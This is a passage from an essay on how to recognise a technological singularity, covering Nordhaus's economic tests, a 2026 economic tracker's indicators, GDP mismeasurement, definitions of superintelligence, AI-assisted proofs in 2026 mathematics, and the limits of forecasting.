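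Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that growth in Nordhaus's model accelerates even though technology improves at a steady rate. The same happens in Aghion and colleagues' model of production by machines.

### Six tests on US data

Nordhaus circulated a first version of the paper in September 2015, revised it in January 2017, and published the final version in a journal under the same title (Nordhaus 2021). The 2017 and 2021 versions list the same six tests. The 2015 list, which the forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarises, included two others, that capital should become very cheap and that wages should rise faster and faster. Nordhaus replaced these with tests of substitutability and unmeasured productivity.

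All three versions conclude that the singularity is not near. In the opening pages of the 2021 article, which the blog post *Professor Nordhaus* (2024) reprints, Nordhaus calls this conclusion tentative and says the tests can give early warning. The results below are from the 2017 version.

The **substitutability** test checks whether the elasticity of substitution is above 1, as the supply route requires. Earlier estimates fall on both sides of 1, including 0.7 for US manufacturing and 1.25 in a recent international study. Nordhaus's own estimate for US businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technical progress helped capital and labour equally, but 0.66 if it steadily favoured one of them. Information capital has mostly replaced other capital easily since 1929, but the elasticity for computers was only 0.6 between 2000 and 2015. Nordhaus calls the test's result ambiguous.

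**Productivity growth.** Productivity should grow faster and faster as a singularity approaches. Nordhaus examined US total factor productivity by decade since 1890 and found that its growth rose until the 1950s and then slowed, averaging 1.0% a year from 2000 to 2014. He adds that even an acceleration would be weak evidence of a singularity, since productivity can accelerate for many reasons.

**Capital share.** The theory predicts that capital's share of income will approach 100%. Nordhaus counted all income other than workers' pay as capital income, using data from 1948 to 2015, and found that the share had risen by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when the share passes 80%. At that rate, starting from about 40%, the United States would reach an 80% share in about 2100, give or take 20 years. He thinks the figures probably overstate the rise,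 because they include housing and the income of self-employed people.

**Capital-to-output ratio.** In Nordhaus's model, the stock of capital, adjusted for quality, grows faster than output. In US data since 1960, capital has grown slightly more slowly than output. The stock of computers and software has grown modestly relative to output, but it has been too small a share of total capital to raise the overall ratio.

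If an economic singularity is approaching, information capital should eventually make up nearly all capital. In Nordhaus's data, its share of private assets was rising, mainly because of software and research, although the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen. At the average pace of 1960 to 2012, information capital would not reach 80% of private assets for more than a century.

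**Unmeasured productivity.** If statisticians miss improvements in information technology, the businesses that use it should appear to become more productive without a measured cause. For example, if an airline's software improved but the statisticians missed it, the airline would seem to fly more passengers with the same inputs. Nordhaus looked for such gains in industry data from 1987 to 2014. Only the computer and electronics industry stood out, with productivity growth of 8% a year, and he found no general acceleration elsewhere.

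Two tests were therefore positive, three negative and one ambiguous. The projected dates are the weakest part of the exercise because they assume that the capital share and the information capital share keep rising at their past pace, whereas a singularity involves acceleration.

The 80% threshold also comes from a single simulation. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year when capital receives only 55% of income. An economy where AI accelerates research could also grow rapidly before capital's share of income rises much, since new technology can raise output without replacing workers.

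The substitutability test relies on data from machines that could not do most human work, so AI may raise the elasticity above its past value. Jones and Tonetti find that the elasticity between *tasks* is well below 1, but capital can still replace labour if machines learn to do the tasks. In a hospital, for example, more diagnosis hardly makes up for a lack of nursing, but machines might learn to do both.

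### The Takeoff Tracker

In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched the Takeoff Tracker (now called the Transformation Tracker), a monthly set of 12 US indicators based partly on Nordhaus's tests. The lab is looking for an economic change at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker keeps three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, the capital share and the information capital share. The lab dropped substitutability because up-to-date estimates are hard to maintain and interpret. It dropped unmeasured productivity because no regular data exist, and the capital-to-output ratio because economists can't be sure which way it should move.

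The added indicators include output growth, labour productivity, real interest rates, energy use and *network-adjusted capital shares*. A network-adjusted share is the fraction of the money spent on a product that goes to owners of capital anywhere in the supply chain. Suppose a company sells a device for $100, pays $30 in wages, keeps $30 as a return on its capital and buys $40 of parts. If the parts maker's income is split equally between workers and owners, owners of capital receive $30 + $20 = $50, or 50% of the price. A share of 100% would mean that machines could make the product, and every part of it, without human labour.

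To decide whether an indicator is unusually high, the lab compares it with simulated histories:

1. It fits a straight trend to the data, usually from 1997 to 2019, and measures how far the indicator tends to stray from the trend and for how long.
2. It uses this model to generate many artificial histories, and fits the model again to each, which allows for errors in estimating the trend.
3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 trend level.
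4. It compares the actual average over the past year with the simulated averages.

A result at or above the 95th percentile of the simulations counts as strong evidence. A result from the 80th up to the 95th percentile is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory. Anything else is neutral.

In the version stored in June, two indicators showed strong evidence, three showed mild evidence and seven were neutral. By the 1 July update, the rating for real interest rates had moved from neutral to mild.

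| Indicator | Evidence on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Output growth | Neutral |
| Total factor productivity growth | Neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
| Capital share | Strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share in electronics | Neutral |
| Highest network-adjusted capital share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
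| Software as a share of software and research assets | Mild |
| Software and research as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth in energy consumption | Neutral |
| Growth in electricity generation | Mild |

The lab sees no decisive evidence of a transformation. An indicator that had only fluctuated around its 2010 level would still have a 20% chance of showing mild or strong evidence, so two or three of the twelve would normally do so by chance. Six did, but the indicators overlap. For example, two concern software, and a boom in data centres could raise several at once.

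### Trends older than AI

Both indicators with strong evidence continue trends that began long before generative AI. The tracker gives them this rating because it compares today's values with the 2010 level. For example, a share that has risen by 0.3 percentage points a year since 1997 would be 4.8 points above its 2010 level in 2026. If the share rarely strays more than 3 points from its trend, the tracker would report strong evidence even though the trend hasn't changed.

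The lab made this choice because it regards a persistent rise as evidence. That is consistent with Nordhaus's simulation, in which the capital share rises for decades before growth explodes. The choice also sets a stricter test for indicators that had been falling. But it prevents the tracker from separating a new effect of AI from an old trend with another cause. A second rating, measured against a continuation of the earlier trend, would show whether that trend had changed.

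The capital share may have risen for reasons other than cheaper machines. According to *Capital Composition and the Declining Labor Share*, most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour are around 1 or below. If the elasticity is below 1, cheaper machines lower the capital share, so they can't explain its rise. Other possible causes include rising house prices and higher profits at companies with little competition.

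The speed of a rise in the capital share would be more informative than the rise itself. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the share gains 15 percentage points in about four years, eight times the pace that Nordhaus measured after 2000. A rise that fast would be hard to mistake for the old trend.

The information equipment share has a similar problem. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that the share fell from 2000 to 2015 and has since returned to its level of the early 2000s. Data centres probably explain some of the recovery, but the share was last this high just after a stock market bubble burst, and no singularity followed.

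### Which way should capital and interest rates move?

Nordhaus expects the capital-to-output ratio to rise, while the Stanford Digital Economy Lab thinks it would probably fall eventually, because each unit of capital would produce more and more. Part of the disagreement may be about how to measure capital. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.25, machinery increased 10,000-fold and output 297-fold. Suppose the increase in machinery came from having ten times as many machines, each doing 1,000 times as much. The ratio of machinery to output then rises 34-fold if machinery is adjusted for quality, but falls by 97% if one simply counts machines.

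Both predictions can therefore be right about the same economy. Nordhaus used quality-adjusted data, which fits his prediction, but the result depends on how well statisticians measure the quality of computers. The lab adds that some kinds of capital may accumulate before automation raises output much, so the ratio could rise first and fall later.

Economists disagree about interest rates too. The lab expects real rates, meaning rates after inflation, to rise for two reasons. More productive machines earn a higher return, and people who expect to be much richer see less reason to save. In a standard model,

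real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in consumption per person,

where γ measures how much less people value an extra dollar as they get richer. If impatience is 1% and γ is 1, a change in expected growth from 2% to 10% raises the real rate from 3% to 11%. Nordhaus, however, wrote in 2017 that the return on capital and real interest rates would fall to zero. This is hard to reconcile with his own model, where output per machine keeps rising.

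The tracker uses the yield on ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds. This is its only indicator that depends directly on what people expect, so it could signal a change before output does. But the yield also rises when the government borrows more or the central bank tightens policy. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise it even if they turned out to be a bad investment. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI may save more, which would lower it. The July move to mild evidence is small, since the lab described rates as elevated but "not decisively outside" their historical range both before and after it.

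Energy use can be a misleading marker because it can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, such as electric cars and hot summers. It could also change little while computing grows enormously, if efficiency keeps improving quickly. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for one computer operation has fallen about ten-trillion-fold since ENIAC, a computer from the 1940s.

### Late signals

Like output growth, most of the tracker's other indicators would show a transformation late, and averaging over a year adds to the delay. If annualised growth jumped from 2% to 10% and stayed there, the one-year average would be 4% after three months and 6% after six. Carollo and colleagues note that the benefits of *general purpose technologies*, which spread widely and lead to many further inventions, also arrive over many years.

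For this reason, neutral readings in mid-2026 are weak evidence against a later explosion, but better evidence against the claim that one was already visible in the economy. Even that is disputed for productivity. Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* argues in a March 2026 update that newly revised US data show signs of gains from AI, whereas Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup mainly to earlier factors. The tracker cannot settle this dispute, because a gain from AI can be real but too small to stand out from past fluctuations.

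### Value missing from GDP

Kurzweil defends forecasts of fast growth by saying that GDP misses free digital products. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, similarly argued in 2015 that productivity was surging but that statisticians had no good way to measure what Silicon Valley produced. For example, a phone's camera can replace a separate camera that once cost $100 or more. If GDP does not fully record the improvement, it understates growth.

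GDP should still capture most of the value of better information technology, even when it misses the improvements themselves, because businesses bought 77% of the technology in the United States in 2002. When a better program helps an airline fill its planes, for example, GDP records the extra flights. The only value GDP can miss entirely is in what consumers buy or use directly, and their purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP.

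Nordhaus calculates that if statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these consumer products by 10 percentage points a year, their estimate of total growth would be too low by 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points (10% of 2.5%), ten times his. An error that large would matter to economists, since total factor productivity was growing by only 1% a year, but it would be far too small to hide a singularity.

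Generative AI has added to the value missing from GDP. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI's *consumer surplus* in the United States had reached $172 billion a year by early 2026. Consumer surplus is the difference between the most people would pay for something and what they do pay. This surplus is less than 0.6% of a $30 trillion economy, and it built up over several years. For true growth to be 20% while official growth was 3%, the missing value would have to increase by about $5 trillion in a single year, which is about 30 times the $172 billion estimate.

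This comparison favours the argument that GDP conceals a singularity, because GDP also leaves out consumer surplus on everything else. People would pay far more than they do for clean water and antibiotics, and radio and television were free long before the internet. A constant gap between GDP and well-being does not affect growth, so the gap could conceal a singularity only if it were widening much faster than it used to.

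A testable version of the defence would therefore predict how fast the gap should widen. Researchers could ask a representative sample, the same way every year, how much money they would want in exchange for giving up each free service for a month. They would have to subtract the value of whatever the service replaced, such as a separate camera, and apply the same method to older goods. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab plans to add an indicator based on its GDP-B project, which tries to measure the benefits people get from goods, including free ones. If the missing value grew no faster than GDP for several years, it could no longer explain why a predicted explosion had not appeared.

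## Superhuman intelligence and the limits of prediction

Economic statistics would show the effects of superhuman intelligence only after businesses had put it to use. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used a more direct marker, defining the singularity as the arrival of that intelligence. He also described a second marker, a point beyond which people can no longer foresee what will happen. Many writers merge the two, although either could occur alone. A superhuman machine that only proved theorems might leave most of the future as predictable as before. A nuclear war, which requires no superhuman intelligence, would invalidate nearly every forecast.

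### Greater than human

Vinge expected technology to create "entities with greater than human intelligence", and he listed four ways this could happen:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman entity.
- People and computers become so closely connected that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
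- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, so his range has about four years left. He based it largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also wrote that if the singularity were not going to happen, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the complex design work it required. Processor clock speeds did level off around then, but total computing power kept growing. Someone who tracked only clock speed would have wrongly concluded that the singularity would not happen.

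The third route makes the threshold hard to place. Vinge thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test. If such a pair counts as superhuman, people had crossed the threshold before he wrote the essay. A usable definition therefore has to specify whether the people in the comparison may use computers.

He also distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a better kind of mind. Speed is easy to measure. A mind running a million times faster than a person's would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. But he doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce any human insight. He thought strong superhumanity mattered more, but he proposed no test for it because he found it hard to say what it would be like.

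### One field, most fields or all

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence more strictly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as a mind that "greatly exceeds" human thinking ability in "virtually all" the fields that matter to people. This definition adds a margin ("greatly") and a breadth ("virtually all") without quantifying either.

| Test | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|
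| Better than the best people in one field | Met, in chess since 1997 |
| Better than the best people in most fields | Depends on the list of fields |
| Better than the best people in every field | Not met |
| Far better in virtually every field (Bostrom) | Not met |

The second test is easy to manipulate. Suppose a list has ten fields and AI leads in four of them, including mathematics. If someone splits mathematics into six branches and AI leads in all six, it leads in nine of fifteen fields, a majority. The third test has the opposite weakness, because a single field where AI lags can delay it for years after AI has transformed everything else.

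None of these tests requires progress to accelerate. Sandberg describes a sketch by Yudkowsky in which machine intelligence seems to leap because the human range is narrow. If people score between 95 and 105 on some scale, and machines start at zero and gain 5 points a year, the machines take 19 years to reach the human range and two more to cross it.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In mathematics, AI crossed much of the range of human ability in 16 months. It reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, in July 2025 and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. Mathematics is a good test case because computers can check the results.

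On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that this was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) takes up his remark and asks whether AI is about to "solve" mathematics, as many people say it has solved chess.

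The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and dozens of people compiled the code. Two independent programs confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

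This is superhuman mathematics in that nobody had managed it in 167 years, but a person took part. Alpöge says he combined two ideas in a simple setting and guided the work towards a similar situation in the full problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" him "near the finish line". For primes up to X, Claude proposed chaining together about √X theta lifts, which carry mathematical functions from one setting to another. Primes up to a million would take about a thousand lifts.

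The proof is therefore better evidence for Vinge's third route, a person and a computer working together, than for a machine that surpasses people on its own. An unreleased version of Claude failed to prove the hypothesis when Anthropic staff asked it to try in the summer. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude made progress on a related problem, raising the share of these zeros proved to lie on the line from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%.

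OpenAI's October release of 377 results is better evidence for AI working alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that most of these results came from a single prompt.

Even "best at mathematics" would need more than one test. *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) argues that machines now produce a real but narrow part of mathematics, a subject whose purpose is human understanding. Mathematicians also choose problems, invent concepts and explain proofs to one another. Alpöge released no readable paper with his proof, so it doesn't show that AI can both find and explain an argument of that size.

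### Where AI still fell short

The evidence that AI had not passed the best people in every field is clearer outside mathematics. In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview failed one in five software tasks that take an expert about three hours. Newer models do better, but AI research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind still depended on people in October.

Forecasting is another example. In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey that asked *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, when AI would beat them. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's summary overstated the superforecasters' confidence in AI. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but both organisations treated AI's victory as still to come.

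### A forecast with an exact threshold

The most carefully specified forecast of broad human-level AI comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked its panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists would agree that AGI exists. A commercially available system would have to meet two conditions:

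- It outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. The comparison is with people's performance in 2025.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance. If it happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave it an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

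The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, but news reports could easily mistake it for the date at which experts think AGI becomes more likely than not. Someone who gave exactly the median expert's answers would put the overall chance of AGI at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would reach even odds only in the late 2050s.

The threshold requires a broader range of ability than any person has, since nobody is among the best tenth of professionals in every office job. But it is lower than Bostrom's, because one in ten professionals in each occupation could still outperform the machine. A footnote to the institute's post instead describes the milestone as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Panellists who had that version in mind would probably have given later dates.

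The panel answered before the autumn's mathematical results. Those results might change people's expectations, but they do little to meet the threshold directly, because mathematics is only one of hundreds of occupations.

### The argument for a horizon

Vinge's second marker follows from an argument about how minds solve problems. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests changes on living creatures over many generations. People can imagine the results of an action before they take it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A superhuman mind could run these mental simulations faster still, and could create even more intelligent minds in even less time. Vinge concludes that the result would differ from the human past as much as people differ from other animals, and so "our models must be discarded".

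He supported this with the experience of science-fiction writers, who had once set their wildest stories millions of years ahead but now found that careful extrapolation led to something unknowable in the near future.

Faster progress might shorten the period people can foresee, but this gives no reason to expect foresight to fail completely. Suppose people can foresee 20 years of progress at the present pace. If progress becomes ten times faster, they can still foresee the same developments, but these will take only two years. Only strong superhumanity could create a real barrier, because its ideas might be beyond human understanding at any speed. Yet Vinge makes predictions even about a world with strong superhumanity, such as minds that copy and merge parts of themselves.

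Many people call this barrier an *event horizon*, after the boundary around a black hole. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft*, a forum post about the singularity, points out that the 1993 essay mentions neither black holes nor event horizons. Another commenter adds that physics works at an event horizon and breaks down only at or near the singularity inside. This second commenter also notes that people already predict the future badly, so a test must show that prediction has become worse.

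### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky illustrates the strong version of the claim with a comparison to Deep Blue. The usual objection is that a chess beginner who cannot predict any of the computer's moves can still predict that it will win.

Chess ratings make this precise. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

of the available points. That is 50% for equals, 91% for a lead of 400 points and 99% for a lead of 800. As the stronger player improves, the moves become harder for the opponent to predict, but the result becomes easier.

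Alpöge gives a mathematical example. He writes that when he saw how accurately OpenAI's model had handled an equation in an earlier proof, he "immediately understood Navier-Stokes was going to fall". He predicted the result without knowing the proof, although he published the remark only afterwards.

The objection refutes the claim that nobody could predict anything. However, it relies on knowing the player's goal, which is clear in chess. People might not know the goals of a superhuman intelligence, or which of its goals conflict. If they did know, they could predict that it would probably succeed, but they might not foresee the side effects of its methods. A test of the prediction horizon should therefore score forecasts of results separately from forecasts of how they come about.

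### Forecast errors and disagreement

The *Brier score* measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.25. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025). AI did reach that level, so the superforecasters scored about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84.

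Later forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year, but AI did so within a year. The panel surveyed in spring 2026 expected the length of software tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time to rise from 1.5 hours to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

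These errors are large, but they are weak evidence for a horizon because they all go in the same direction. Forecasters who consistently underestimate the speed of AI progress can correct for this by predicting earlier dates. The future would be harder to predict if errors grew in both directions, because no simple correction would help. The examples also come from one fast-moving subject, and people may have picked them because they were surprising.

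A better test would be to ask forecasters the same set of questions every year about events one, two, five and ten years ahead, and compare their accuracy with that of a simple rule, such as continuing the past trend. The prediction horizon would be the longest range at which forecasters still beat the rule. If it shrank from ten years to five and then to two, the horizon would be approaching.

The spread of expert forecasts is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. Experts can also agree and be wrong, as most were about the olympiad. Some apparent disagreement arises because experts are forecasting different events. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, gives much earlier dates than the Forecasting Research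 Institute's panel, but its model was built around the arrival of an AI so good at coding that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using it.

### Whether specialists can still follow

Another sign of a horizon would be that specialists can no longer understand new results even after they appear. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) raises this concern. In this declaration of 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, accept that AI can solve major open problems but call solving them "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In the past, a solution to a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians then discussed and simplified until, ideally, a student could learn it from a textbook. AI can produce solutions faster than people can complete that process.

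Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, offers the beginnings of a scale. He ranks three AI-assisted results by how "digested" they are:

| Result | How far people can follow it |
|---|---|
| Breakdown of the Euler equations for ideal fluids | A readable proof exists |
| Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without outside forces | The strategy is clear, but the text needs a proper rewrite |
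| Generalized Riemann hypothesis | Only computer code exists |

On this scale, the Riemann proof is barely digested. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a written version would run to about 60,000 pages. Alpöge has admitted that his original figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

But a proof may be unreadable only because it was written hastily. Alpöge expects massive simplifications and says he may have made many poor choices. Within days, *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) had divided the argument into 14 components and traced the difficulty to a single estimate. Human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker statement in October, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

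The test could also have given a positive result long before AI. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind notes that the classification of finite simple groups takes up thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. The test should therefore measure whether mathematicians can collectively understand a result.

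A readable text can make a proof seem better understood than it is. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written one. People might follow the written argument and still not understand the proof that the computer checked.

Researchers could turn Tao's ranking into a measurement by recording what share of major results have, within a year, an explanation that independent specialists accept. The fixed period matters because the newest results always look the least understood. The proofs of autumn 2026 could be assessed in autumn 2027. A falling share could mean either that the results were too deep for specialists to explain or that there were too many to explain in time. Only the first would suggest that AI had moved beyond human understanding.

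AI may also help people keep up. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. A specialist had been reading the proof for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after it went online, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

### A new form of organisation

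Another definition of the singularity is a change in how life or society is organised. Valentin Turchin called such a change a *metasystem transition*, in which separate systems join into a larger one with a new level of control. Single cells formed multicellular organisms in this way, and individual animals formed societies. People, perhaps together with machines, might similarly become parts of a "superorganism".

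Francis Heylighen expects this fairly soon. In his account, which Sandberg summarises, competition for scarce resources favours technologies that do more with less. People also leave solutions where others can find and improve them, as on the internet, so better communication speeds up innovation and coordinates more of the world.

The definition has no threshold because these transitions happen gradually. At first, the new control system does little more than coordinate the parts. The parts specialise and come to depend on the whole only later. Sandberg says the transition is "undefined" unless there is a detailed model of how the parts behave. One could choose a measure, such as the share of people who could not survive without the larger system. But most city dwellers already depend on distant farms and power stations, so that test might place the singularity in the past.
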